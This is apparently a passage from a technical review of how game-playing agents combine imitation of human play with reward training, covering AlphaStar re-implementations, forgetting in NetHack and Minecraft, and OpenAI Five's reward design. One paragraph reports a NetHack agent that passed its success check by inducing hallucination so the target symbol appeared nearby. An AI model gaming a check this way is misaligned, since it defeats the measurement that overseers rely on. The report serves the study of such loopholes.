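After training a clone to imitate human players, TStarBot-X's designers copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but in several runs it settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling rush or the Roach push. Agents throughout the league used few kinds of units. The penalty for departing from the clone's play and the pseudo-rewards for following human strategies were not enough to keep play varied.

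The slow hardware explains part of this. After each reset to the clone, an exploiter needs enough training to threaten the main agent again. AlphaStar's main exploiters trained for up to about a day between resets. The same number of steps would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware, and exploiters given less time could hardly catch up with the main agent.

More computing power may not remove the problem. TStarBot-X's designers counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens in Zerg mirror matches. They suggest that training all three races together, which none of the smaller projects had enough computing power to do, may make a league more diverse.

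Huang and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaStar for ten days, and its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that late in training, a strong main agent becomes harder to beat for an exploiter that has to search the whole range of strategies without guidance. So they gave most of their exploiters a human strategy to follow. AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards taught these strategies poorly, because an agent can collect most of the reward for a build order by making the common units and skipping the one that the strategy depends on. In a test on six human build orders that the main agent executed badly, exploiters trained with these pseudo-rewards for 4 × 10⁸ steps never got the last item of any build order right.

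Their replacement rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and adds an imitation loss that pushes the agent towards making the item it missed. With both changes, exploiters completed the last item in 50 to 80 per cent of the games in which they had made all the earlier items correctly. Wang and colleagues also noticed that their main agent followed a given z only partly. It won between 35 and 65 per cent of games against the version with no z, depending on which z it received.

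These findings make AlphaStar's ablation, in which z added 140 Elo, harder to interpret. An agent may gain that much while executing many of the human strategies poorly, and a reward that made it follow them more strictly might have made it stronger or weaker. Huang and colleagues used the stricter reward only for exploiters, so they did not test its effect on a main agent.

### Choosing what the agent stays close to

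All three teams kept AlphaStar's penalty for departing from the clone. The two Tencent teams also penalised some agents for departing from an earlier reward-trained agent. *TStarBot-X* argues that this second penalty can help because its clone was so weak that holding the main agent close to it prevented efficient improvement. AlphaStar's clones played at the level of Diamond, the fifth of the seven leagues, whereas TStarBot-X's clone lost games to players in Platinum, one league lower. The paper attributes this weakness to a policy network less than a third the size of AlphaStar's and to training only on Zerg mirror matches.

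They therefore added a penalty for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier, measured as D(old ‖ new) and applied only in the first four minutes of each game. Like any moving anchor, this has much the same effect as a λ that shrinks over time. It is unclear how far the new penalty replaced the original one, because the published loss function still contains the penalty for departing from the clone and the designers do not give either term's weight.

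The moving anchor was one of three additions. The other two brought in more human knowledge:

- Diversified league training gives the exploiters better starting points. The designers fine-tuned the clone on six sets of replays, each featuring one unit or strategy, such as the flying Mutalisk or an attack with workers, and started exploiters from these specialists. At a reset, an exploiter can also continue from an earlier exploiter that still wins 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent.
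- Rule-guided policy search penalises the main agent for ignoring six hand-written rules. One of them is to construct a building that unlocks anti-air units after seeing an enemy air unit.

To measure each component's contribution, the designers trained four leagues for seven days each on the full hardware, starting with the copied AlphaStar league and adding one component at a time. Diversified exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger but the league as a whole only slightly stronger. The rules helped a little, and the moving anchor greatly improved both the main agents and the league. In the main run, the designers switched on the anchor after 42 days, and the main agent's rating started to climb faster.

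The evidence favours loosening the tie to a weak clone, but it is limited. The designers ran each league only once, and they tested the moving anchor only together with the other two additions, so its benefit may depend on them. They also did not test the simplest alternative, a smaller λ on the original penalty.

SCC and ROA-Star let some exploiters start from the main agent instead of the clone. Wang and colleagues call this agent branching. A new agent copies the current main agent and trains with an extra reward for one chosen human strategy. They found that exploiters rewarded only for winning seldom learned the reaper rush, an early Terran attack. With branching, exploiters learned to execute it well, and the main agent learned to stop it. In ROA-Star, the exploiters that start from the main agent are also penalized for differing from that past main agent, while the main agent is still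 penalized for differing from the clone.

Wang and colleagues also protected their clone at the start of reward training. The untrained value function's noisy estimates made the first updates unstable, so they froze the policy for 50 training steps while the value function learned. SCC's league then trained only in Terran mirror matches. The clone had learned from games against all three races, so reward training could have erased its skill against Protoss and Zerg. Instead, the win rate against those races on the training map rose from about 10 per cent for the clone to 99 to 100 per cent for the final agent. The opponent in these games was a built-in program that cheats by seeing the whole map and gathering extra resources. Beating a scripted program mostly takes sound economy and unit control, so the test can't show whether the agent kept the subtler human strategies for those match-ups.

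Human replays can also be useful without training the agent to imitate them. Huang and colleagues trained a network on replays to infer the opponent's hidden units and buildings from what the agent can see. They kept this network fixed during reward training, fed its inferences to the agent, and rewarded the agent for scouting that made them more accurate. After five days, this raised the win rate against an opponent specialising in one Stalker strategy from 22 to 52 per cent, and against three other specialists by 6 to 10 percentage points.

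### Matches against strong players

TStarBot-X beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. Both Grandmasters played Zerg, but Wang and colleagues point out that neither Master player specialised in it. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was poor at handling several fronts at once.

SCC won 17 of 20 test games against four players ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster, then beat two top professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. An agent exactly as good as the professionals would win all four games one time in 16, so those matches alone are weak evidence that SCC was better than them. In one game, SCC massed Vikings and landed them as ground units, which people seldom do, and some players adopted the strategy. The penalty for departing from human play therefore did not stop SCC from finding unusual strategies.

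Researchers disagree about whether SCC's matches were fair. SCC averaged about 400 actions per minute by the end of training, which Wang and colleagues call comparable to the rate of top players. Huang and colleagues say this rate far exceeds human rates because SCC had no limit on its actions. They kept ROA-Star's average below 240.

ROA-Star faced the hardest test because its opponents could study it. Three professionals each played 20 games against it in two sessions a week apart, and they watched replays between games. Most of them earned more for winning.

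| Opponent | World rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's record |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |

ROA-Star played two best-of-three matches against herO, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 1–2. Against the other three players it won 32 of 60 games, or 53 per cent, with a standard error of about 6 points. This record is that of an equal, although Huang and colleagues call the agent superhuman. ROA-Star led each of the three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned its habits. AlphaStar's ladder opponents had no chance to learn its habits, yet Huang and colleagues note that some Grandmasters still beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush.

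### Learning from recorded games alone

*AlphaStar Unplugged* removes self-play. Its agents learn from about 1.4 million recorded games and may not play new ones to gather training data. This takes far less computing power and makes it possible to measure what reward can add to imitation when both come from the same games.

Fine-tuned cloning, which AlphaStar's designers also used, uses the reward in the simplest way. A game's result affects only whether the clone trains on that game in the last stage.

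Offline reinforcement learning uses the result to judge individual actions. In DeepMind's version, called offline actor-critic, training goes through four steps.

1. A clone learns to imitate the recorded players.
2. A value function learns to predict, from each recorded position, who went on to win.
3. A copy of the clone trains further on the same records. It raises the probability of a recorded action if the predicted result improved afterwards, and lowers it if the prediction got worse.
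4. Each adjustment carries a weight, the agent's probability for the action divided by the clone's, so that actions the agent has given up count for less.

A different approach keeps a policy that imitates human players and adds tree search during play, using a learned model of the game. All the agents in the table play all three races.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Clone | 1,380 |
| Fine-tuned clone | 1,485 |
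| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Offline actor-critic with a more stable update | 1,563 |
| Clone with a learned model, no search | 1,425 |
| The same with search during play | 1,578 |

The best agent is rated 198 points above the plain clone, and imitating better games would have accounted for 105 of those points. DeepMind emphasises that its offline agents win at least 90 per cent of games against a version of the original AlphaStar clone that plays all three races. That clone is rated 1,171, so about half of the best agent's lead over it comes from better cloning. The final AlphaStar, which used separate networks for each race and far more computation, is rated 2,968. Judging recorded actions by their results helps, but most of AlphaStar's strength came from playing new games.

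Staying close to the recorded players matters even more in offline training than in self-play. An agent that overrates an unusual attack in self-play will try it, lose, and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try the attack, so the error remains. DeepMind showed the importance of staying close by changing the value function in step 3. When it stayed fixed as a prediction of how well the human players would do, the agent improved and kept its gains. When it instead followed the agent's own changing policy, the win rate rose at first, then fell as the agent moved away from the players' behaviour.

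Training the agent on search results caused the same problem, and the policy collapsed onto a few actions with inflated values. Using search only during play was safe. But when the researchers trained a new agent to imitate the searching agent and then added search to it, the new agent played worse than it did without search. The records could support one step of improvement over human play, but not a second.

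Several standard offline methods did no better than the clone, and one of them, which learns a value for every action, won no games. Telling the clone to play like winners had no effect, and the agent seemed to ignore the instruction. Winning is a weak signal of skill in these records, because the winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

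### StarCraft II agents of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards language models. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) fine-tunes a small language model on 30,800 to 39,900 examples of human play per race and leaves planning to a larger, general-purpose model. The agent's habits of play still come from human data, but its strategic judgement comes from a model that learned mostly from text. The agents play a text-based version of the game, and most win rates come from 50 matches, so their standard error is up to 7 percentage points. *Reflection of Episodes* (2025) trains an agent on an expert's games and its own, to make its decisions easier to interpret.

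Other researchers use the replays, or the game, for different purposes. *Play Like Champions* (2026) uses StarCraft II replays to learn how to coach human players, and says reinforcement learning has only partly met the challenge of such games. *Compiled Agency* (2026) studies coding agents as researchers who develop game-playing AI, and StarCraft II is one of its games. The survey *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents AlphaStar's method of imitation followed by league training as the approach to the full game. The results from 2020 to 2023 therefore remain the most direct evidence on how imitation and game reward interact when computing power is limited.

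### Where the comparisons hold

The three teams agree that a clone is worth starting from, that copying AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale leaves the exploiters too weak, and that human strategies can make exploiters stronger. All three took the penalty from AlphaStar, but none removed it while keeping everything else the same, so their work doesn't add a second measurement to the 380 Elo that Vinyals and colleagues found.

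Claims to have improved on AlphaStar need the same care. Huang and colleagues' copy of AlphaStar trained for ten days, or about 10¹⁰ steps per main agent, a twentieth of the original's training. ROA-Star's lowest win rate against any agent from either league was 44 per cent, and the copy's was 1 per cent. That is strong evidence for ROA-Star's method with this much training. With as much training as AlphaStar had, the advantage might be smaller, because a new exploiter would have time to become a strong opponent. The league that TStarBot-X was compared with had even less training, seven days at a slower speed.

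How much computation these projects saved depends on the measure. SCC processed about 1/60 as many steps per second as AlphaStar, but Wang and colleagues put its experience at 30 years of play per agent, about a seventh of AlphaStar's 200. Huang and colleagues claim to have used orders of magnitude fewer resources, but their main agent trained for 4.4 × 10¹⁰ steps, nearly a quarter of AlphaStar's 1.9 × 10¹¹.

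There is also a limit to how far the method can be scaled down. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* describes a version that fits on one ordinary machine. The code ran as expected, but its developers call the final performance "not ideal". They suspect that AlphaStar's heavy use of human data led it to imitate instead of exploring, though they did not test this.

Each team changed the network, race, replays and league along with the computing power, so their results can't isolate how scale affects the best penalty weight. TStarBot-X comes closest, and its results suggest that the quality of the clone matters more than the amount of computing power. An experiment could separate the two by training the same agent with different amounts of computing power, using a strong and a weak clone as the anchor and several penalty weights λ for each.

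## Experiments on what reward training makes an imitator forget

Experiments in single-player games can show what happens without a penalty for departing from the clone, a question the StarCraft re-implementations left open. Researchers train a clone, continue training it on the game's reward with and without an addition meant to preserve its behaviour, and compare the two agents. In a StarCraft league, a falling win rate may only mean that the opponents have improved. Minecraft and NetHack stay the same during training, so a falling score means that the agent has got worse. Researchers can also place the agent late in the game and test whether it still has a particular skill.

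### How a skill disappears before the agent needs it

An agent can forget a copied skill if it trains for a long time on the near part of a game before reaching the far part, where it needs the skill. Wołczyk and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In a state coverage gap, the agent has learned only the far part and must learn the near part from scratch. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has learned to imitate play throughout the game, but its errors near the start usually stop it from getting far. Clones of human players mostly have the second problem.

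Wołczyk and colleagues also built a toy task that is small enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right with probability

σ(w·o + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and w and b are its only parameters. Suppose the agent starts with both at zero and trains on the return trip until it steps left 95 per cent of the time. Each update changes w by o times as much as it changes b. If c is 0.1, nearly all the learning goes into b, which has the same effect on both trips, so the agent also steps left on the way out.

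Reward training on the outward trip then raises b until the agent steps right 95 per cent of the time. This reverses its behaviour on the return trip, where it now steps right 94 per cent of the time and never gets home. If c is 1, the changes to w and b cancel exactly on the return trip, and the agent keeps its skill. Forgetting depends on how much the two parts of the task share parameters. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, forgetting also got worse as they moved the apple further away, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip.

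### Ways to preserve a clone

Researchers combined recorded play with reward before they studied this kind of forgetting. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), Hester and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games, first on recordings alone and then on reward. The agent learns a value for every action and picks the action with the highest value. An imitation loss pushes the value of the recorded action above the others by a set margin. Without this loss, an action that nobody took in the recordings could have a high value by accident. Once the agent starts playing, it trains on both its own games and the recordings. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), these agents generally started better, learned faster and earned more reward than the same kind of agent trained without recordings.

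*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced the recordings with a teacher, an already trained agent. A new agent learns from reward while a second loss pushes it towards the teacher's actions. On 30 tasks, using one teacher made training up to 1.5 times faster, and the new agent soon outperformed the teacher. The purpose was to save training time rather than to prevent forgetting, since a new agent has no skills to lose.

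Wołczyk and colleagues tested four ways of protecting an agent that does start with skills:

- Kickstarting is a KL penalty like AlphaStar's, which applies in the situations that the agent itself reaches.
- Continued cloning penalises the same divergence in stored situations from earlier play, so the agent keeps rehearsing parts of the game it no longer reaches.
- Weight protection, or elastic weight consolidation, adds the loss Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)². Here θᵢ* is the clone's value for parameter i, θᵢ is the agent's, and Fᵢ estimates how much the clone's behaviour depends on that parameter.
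- Episodic memory keeps old experience in the store from which the agent learns, much as Hester and colleagues kept their recordings. It works only with algorithms that can learn from stored experience.

### Minecraft

Online videos of Minecraft don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues therefore recorded the keys and mouse movements of paid contractors as they played, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of this to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They used this network, which identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy, to label about 70,000 hours of video, then trained a clone on the labelled video. In an hour of play, the clone made 0.19 crafting tables on average, against 5.44 for the contractors. To make it better at opening a game, they trained it further on videos of players starting new worlds, and called the result the early-game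 model.

In the reward stage, the agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. It earned reward for each item on the way, from 1/8 for a log to 8 for the pickaxe. This reward can mislead the agent. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to collect stone is to dig straight down, but that leaves behind the crafting table it needs for a stone pickaxe.

The usual bonus for randomness helps little in Minecraft, where random key presses almost never lead to anything new. Baker and colleagues replaced it with a KL penalty for departing from the clone, so an agent with no preference between actions does what a person would probably do. The penalty weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 per cent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.027. They had found that a high weight kept the agent from improving its reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills.

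| Starting point | Penalty | Reward per game | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | no, randomness bonus instead | almost none | never reliably collects logs |
| Clone of all the videos | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | no | stalls after 100,000 games | crafting tables |
| Early-game model | yes | 25 | diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of games and found diamonds in almost 20 per cent. Contractors with the same goal did so in 57 and 15 per cent of games, but they made the diamond pickaxe in 12 per cent. Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect only the four items that the early-game model could already obtain. Baker and colleagues conclude that it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop logs and craft planks.

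Their evidence for forgetting is indirect, because they did not test the agent's later skills separately. Each row is a single training run, and the run without the penalty used a lower learning rate, the best of five that they tried. At the standard rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs, although the early-game model could already do so. An agent collects logs from the first minute, so it can't have lost the skill through lack of practice. More likely, the early updates were too large while the value function had barely begun to learn. The penalty limits how far each update can move the policy, so it probably stabilised training as well as protecting later skills, and the comparison measures both effects together.

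A penalty can't preserve a skill that the clone hardly has. The agent that started from the clone of all the videos was also trained with the penalty, but it never learned to smelt iron, probably because the clone almost never did so.

The clone that played best before reward training was a worse starting point than a weaker one. Baker and colleagues trained the original clone further on recordings of contractors building simple houses. The resulting model crafted 213 times as many tables as the original, while the early-game model crafted 2.5 times as many. The agent that started from the house-building model also earned reward faster at first, but after 800,000 games the agent that started from the early-game model had overtaken it and was more likely to smelt iron. A contractor with ten minutes to build a house from wood, sand and dirt has little reason to use a furnace. An anchor policy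 may therefore need a wide range of skills more than immediate strength.

Baker and colleagues' method has since become a standard tool. *MineStudio* (2024), a software package for Minecraft research, includes it as a component.

### NetHack

Wołczyk and colleagues started from a clone with 33 million parameters, trained on 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a rule-based program. Before changing the clone's policy, they trained its value function for 500 million steps, which removes one of the doubts about the Minecraft result. They then compared reward training with and without protection against forgetting, averaging each run's results over 1,000 games.

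| Agent | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Clone before reward training | 5,218 | – |
| Reward training from random parameters | 776 | 1.06 |
| Reward training from the clone | 647 | 1.02 |
| The same, with weight protection | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| The same, with continued cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Without protection, reward training erased the advantage of starting from a clone. Weight protection kept about three quarters of the clone's score, but only the two methods that compare the agent's actions with the clone's improved the score.

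*Dungeons and Data* had trained a NetHack agent with a penalty but without starting from the clone's parameters, a combination missing from AlphaStar's ablation. The agent scored 2,090. Comparing that with 10,588 overstates the value of starting from the clone's parameters, because the earlier study used a smaller network and its clone scored only 1,059.

To check that forgetting was the cause, Wołczyk and colleagues had AutoAscend play until it first entered dungeon level 4 and saved 200 such games. They did the same for Sokoban, a side branch where the player solves box-pushing puzzles. Every 25 million steps, they started each agent from the saved games. The unprotected agent quickly got worse on both. On level 4, agents trained with the KL penalty or continued cloning improved steadily.

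On Sokoban, the KL penalty did worse than continued cloning because it applies only in situations the agent reaches, and early in training the agent never reached the puzzles. Continued cloning kept training the agent on AutoAscend's solutions. But the preserved skill did not help in full games, because an agent that gets only to level 1 or 2 on average rarely finds the puzzles. The agent with the KL penalty filled 0.04 puzzle pits per game, and the one with continued cloning filled none.

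Forgetting the far part of the game can't easily explain the whole loss in NetHack. The clone rarely left the first level but scored 5,218, while the unprotected agent scored 647 on the same level. Some of the lost skill must therefore have been for the first level, though it may have been for situations that come late, such as fighting stronger monsters after thousands of turns, which an agent meets only if it survives that long.

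The other two tasks separate the near and far parts by design. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of connected rooms, Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on Room 7 and beyond, then had it play from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover when the agent reached Room 7 again, after about 20 million steps, but never returned to its old level. With continued cloning or weight protection, the success rate stayed close to the original agent's.

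In the robot task, a simulated arm must hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one attempt. The starting policy could already do the last two stages perfectly. After 100,000 steps without protection against forgetting, its success rate at the last stage was zero, though it still gave high probability to the right action in some positions. An agent can therefore fail completely at a skill after forgetting only part of it. With continued cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts, but without protection it did no better than an arm trained from random parameters. Making the network wider or deeper did not reliably help.

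The KL penalty, the best method in NetHack, failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robot task. The starting policy had not been trained on the early part of either task, so its actions there were meaningless, and the penalty pushed the agent to copy them.

Score is an imperfect measure of progress in NetHack because, as *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) points out, a player can raise it indefinitely without leaving the first level. That study therefore rewards exploring new parts of the map. Wołczyk and colleagues' ranking still holds, since the agent with the highest score also went deepest and explored most. Its average of 10,588 was a record for neural networks in 2024, but newer systems can reach much higher scores. In an example game from *Agent Plasticity* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, had 25,822 points. The two scores are not directly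 comparable, because the second comes from a single game that the model played through a control program that blocked risky prayers.

### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) returned to the diamond task in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, never plays Minecraft during training. They first trained a network on 2,541 hours of Baker and colleagues' contractor recordings to predict how the game responds to each action. They then trained a clone on the same recordings and improved it by reward training inside the predicted game.

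Three parts of this method guard against forgetting. A penalty with a weight of 0.3 discourages the agent from drifting away from a frozen copy of the clone. Reward training changes only the small parts of the network that choose actions and estimate values. Each practice run starts from a point in the human recordings instead of the beginning of a game, so the agent can train on every part of the late game from the outset.

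Hafner and colleagues also made the penalty weight easier to choose. Their update uses only whether an action did better or worse than expected, not by how much. The size of the rewards therefore matters much less, and they report that the balance between the terms needs little adjustment.

Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. A clone built on Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Reward training improved on cloning most for the items hardest to get. Baker and colleagues' agent found diamonds far more often, and within ten minutes, but it had practised in 1.4 million real games.

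Most agents that play many games still rely mainly on imitation. One practical reason, according to *Pixels to Play* (2025), is that reward training needs a way to read the score or result from each game, so it usually covers only one game. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained by imitation on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Its success rate on unseen games was up to 52 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

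The SIMA Team (2025) built SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent for 3D games, by training Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose language model, to imitate human players. They found that mixing in some of the model's original non-game training data was crucial for keeping its other abilities. They then rewarded the agent for completing tasks that a program could check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, which had no reward stage but was also built on a much weaker model. The main results don't compare SIMA 2's play before and after the reward stage, so they don't show how much that stage contributed.

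The SIMA Team did measure what the model lost outside games, relative to its scores before any game training.

| Test | After imitation | After imitation and reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

They call these losses minor, but the mathematics score fell by a quarter. Imitation training caused most of the losses. Reward training then lowered two scores slightly further and raised the third.

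This agrees with findings on language models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reward training with supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce given answers as a clone reproduces human moves. When both learned a new task equally well, reward training preserved older abilities much better. They attribute this to reward training's tendency to find the solution closest to the original model in KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised training caused more forgetting, across several models and tasks.

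The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the collapse in NetHack. Shenfeld and colleagues asked which kind of training loses less when a model learns something new, while Wołczyk and colleagues asked whether an agent keeps the skills it needs later in the same task. A language model usually has some chance of solving a new problem from the start, but the unprotected NetHack agent almost never reached the deeper levels, where it could have practised its copied skills.

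Language models can also forget under reward training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found severe forgetting in models that handle both images and text when they learned a series of tasks. It traces part of this forgetting to a KL penalty that applies only on the current task, although forgetting depends on how far behaviour has drifted on earlier tasks. The NetHack agent forgot Sokoban for the same reason. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models can lose abilities even when the set of training problems never changes, and that replaying their past successes reduces this forgetting.

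### When protection holds the agent back

Wołczyk and colleagues warn that preserving a poor policy can stop the agent from improving. TStarBot-X's designers blamed this for slow progress in StarCraft. But a student can still outperform its teacher, as happened in the kickstarting experiments. The NetHack agent also doubled its clone's score while the KL penalty was still active.

The usual compromise is to shrink the penalty during training. Wołczyk and colleagues halved the weight of their NetHack penalty about every 35,000 training steps. They kept the weight constant for the agent that continued cloning, which may be one reason it scored lower. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft penalty still had about a seventh of its starting weight when training ended, so their result doesn't show whether the agent could have done without it by then.

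Where the penalty applies matters as much as its weight. In NetHack, the clone was a reasonable guide in the situations the agent met, so it made sense to penalise departures from it there. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent needed protection from forgetting only in the rooms that the starting policy had already learned to handle. Wołczyk and colleagues note that in some games it may be hard to tell where the penalty should apply.

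Continued cloning can also do harm if the researchers have discarded the original recordings, because the agent then clones its own early play, which is worse and less varied. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) found that this quickly erased the range of behaviour the agent had learned from the recordings, and that stopping the cloning when reward training began prevented the loss. Researchers without the recordings can still keep the agent close to a frozen copy of the clone, or train only some of the parameters. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* supports the second option for robot models, where training a small set of added parameters preserved much more of the original model's ability than retraining the whole model.

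Staying close to human play might also keep an agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a NetHack experiment in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. The agent passed the success check in 40 per cent of games by taking a drug that made it hallucinate. The check looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, and a hallucinating agent can see that symbol on something else. People seldom play this way, so a penalty for departing from human play would discourage the trick. *AI Finds A Way* also warns that an agent with more human skill may be better at finding such loopholes.

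## OpenAI Five and other agents trained without human games

OpenAI Five had no copied human skills to lose during reward training, because it started from random parameters and learned Dota 2 by playing against itself, without recorded human games. Berner and colleagues name only one use of human data in the system. To vary the training games, the program sometimes changed the items that a hero bought, choosing the new ones according to how often people buy them for that hero. The agent never learned to imitate those purchases.

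OpenAI Five trained without human games, but its designers gave it human knowledge by writing a detailed reward, scripting some decisions and altering the training games to steer what it learned.

### A reward written by people who knew the game

OpenAI Five's designers wrote its reward at the start of the project from their own familiarity with Dota 2 and changed it little afterwards. The reward gives credit for winning and for other things that players generally agree are good.

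| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | +5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks, which strengthens the attackers' computer-controlled soldiers | +6 | every hero |
| Destroying a defensive tower | +2.25 to +4.5 | every hero |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | +5 | every hero |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit | the hero that gains it |
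| Gaining experience | +0.002 per point | the hero that gains it |
| Gaining or losing health | up to ±2 | the hero affected |
| Dying | −1 | the hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the killer |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | the hero concerned |

Killing an enemy hero has a negative reward of its own only because the gold and experience from the kill are already rewarded so heavily. The health term also reflects a human judgement that health matters more to a hero with little left. A hero loses about 0.56 in reward when it falls from full health to half, and about 1.44 when it falls from half to zero.

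The program then adjusts these amounts in three ways. It subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that one team's gain is the other's loss. It shrinks every reward except the one for winning by 40 per cent for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate learning. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes is therefore worth 1.3 instead of 6. It also pools part of each hero's reward with the team's. At the initial setting, 0.3, a hero that earns 10 while its teammates earn nothing keeps 7.6, and each teammate gets 0.6. The designers gradually raised this setting to 1, at which all five heroes share their rewards equally.

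The intermediate rewards matter because the agent discounts future rewards. With a time horizon of 180 seconds, a reward loses about 63 per cent of its value for every three minutes of delay. A win 30 minutes away counts for about 0.0002, less than one unit of gold now. For much of its training, the agent was therefore learning what its designers thought led to winning. By the end of training, they had lengthened the horizon to 14 minutes, which raises the value of the same win to about 0.6.

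### Training on wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment that rewarded the agent only for the result of the game, with a horizon of one hour. They rated agents on a scale where random play scores 0 and a gap of 8.3 points means the higher-rated agent wins about 80 per cent of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that beats beginners but not amateurs, and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

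The result surprised the designers, who had considered the extra rewards important for successful training. Without them, the agent learned much more slowly and seemed better at coordinating fights near the end of the game than at playing the opening. This fits the discounting, since actions near the end are closest to the only reward. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 competently from random parameters when it is rewarded only for winning. The agent was still far below professional level when the experiment ended, so it is unclear how much further the same method would go with OpenAI Five's full computing budget.

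### Decisions that people scripted

Rules based on human practice, rather than the agent, controlled the order in which heroes improved their abilities, what they bought, which items they kept ready for use, and the courier that delivered their purchases. For example, the heroes expected to end the game poorest bought the wards, which reveal parts of the map, because human teams usually give them that job.

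Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could have played better if it had made these decisions itself, but giving it control of one was risky. An agent that misuses a new action at first may learn never to take it, and so never practise the situations where it helps. AlphaStar's designers described the same problem with air units and used human games to overcome it. OpenAI's team gave the agent control of buyback, which means paying gold to revive a dead hero at once, in a small share of the training games and slowly increased that share. In an earlier attempt without this gradual increase, the agent had adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone used buyback badly.

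Early versions of OpenAI Five were too weak to kill Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis, and learned to stay away. They would probably not have tried again once they were strong enough, so the designers set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in each training game. Sometimes even a weak team could then kill it and collect the reward.

OpenAI Five differs from AlphaStar most clearly in long-range planning. AlphaStar trained with build orders sampled from human replays, while OpenAI Five bought items from a fixed list with random changes. As a result, neither agent had to work out a whole economic plan by trial and error.

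### Five heroes in one lane

Dota 2 has three paths, called lanes, between the two bases, and human teams usually spread their heroes across them. At one stage of the project, OpenAI's agents began to move down a single lane as a group of five and fight whoever they met. Berner and colleagues considered this a local optimum, meaning that any small change to the strategy makes it worse, although a very different strategy would be better. Five heroes together tend to win the next fight, but the team loses the gold and experience available in the other lanes.

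To address this, the programmers assigned each hero at random to some of the lanes in every training game and penalised it for leaving them. A hero lost about 9 points, almost twice the reward for winning, for a minute in the wrong lane early in a game. Like AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, the penalty encouraged the agent to follow a plan that the programmers had chosen, but it used no recorded games.

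The team later compared training with and without lane assignments, found little benefit from them, and concluded that they may not have been necessary. However, the team's ablations were mostly small runs of early training, so this one may have missed an effect that appears later. It is therefore uncertain how much any one piece of human knowledge contributed to the agent's success. Group fights also remained central to OpenAI Five's play.

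### Results

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. It lost both of its exhibition games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation and said the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in total.

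By the OG match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second). This counts only the processors that updated the network, which made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost.

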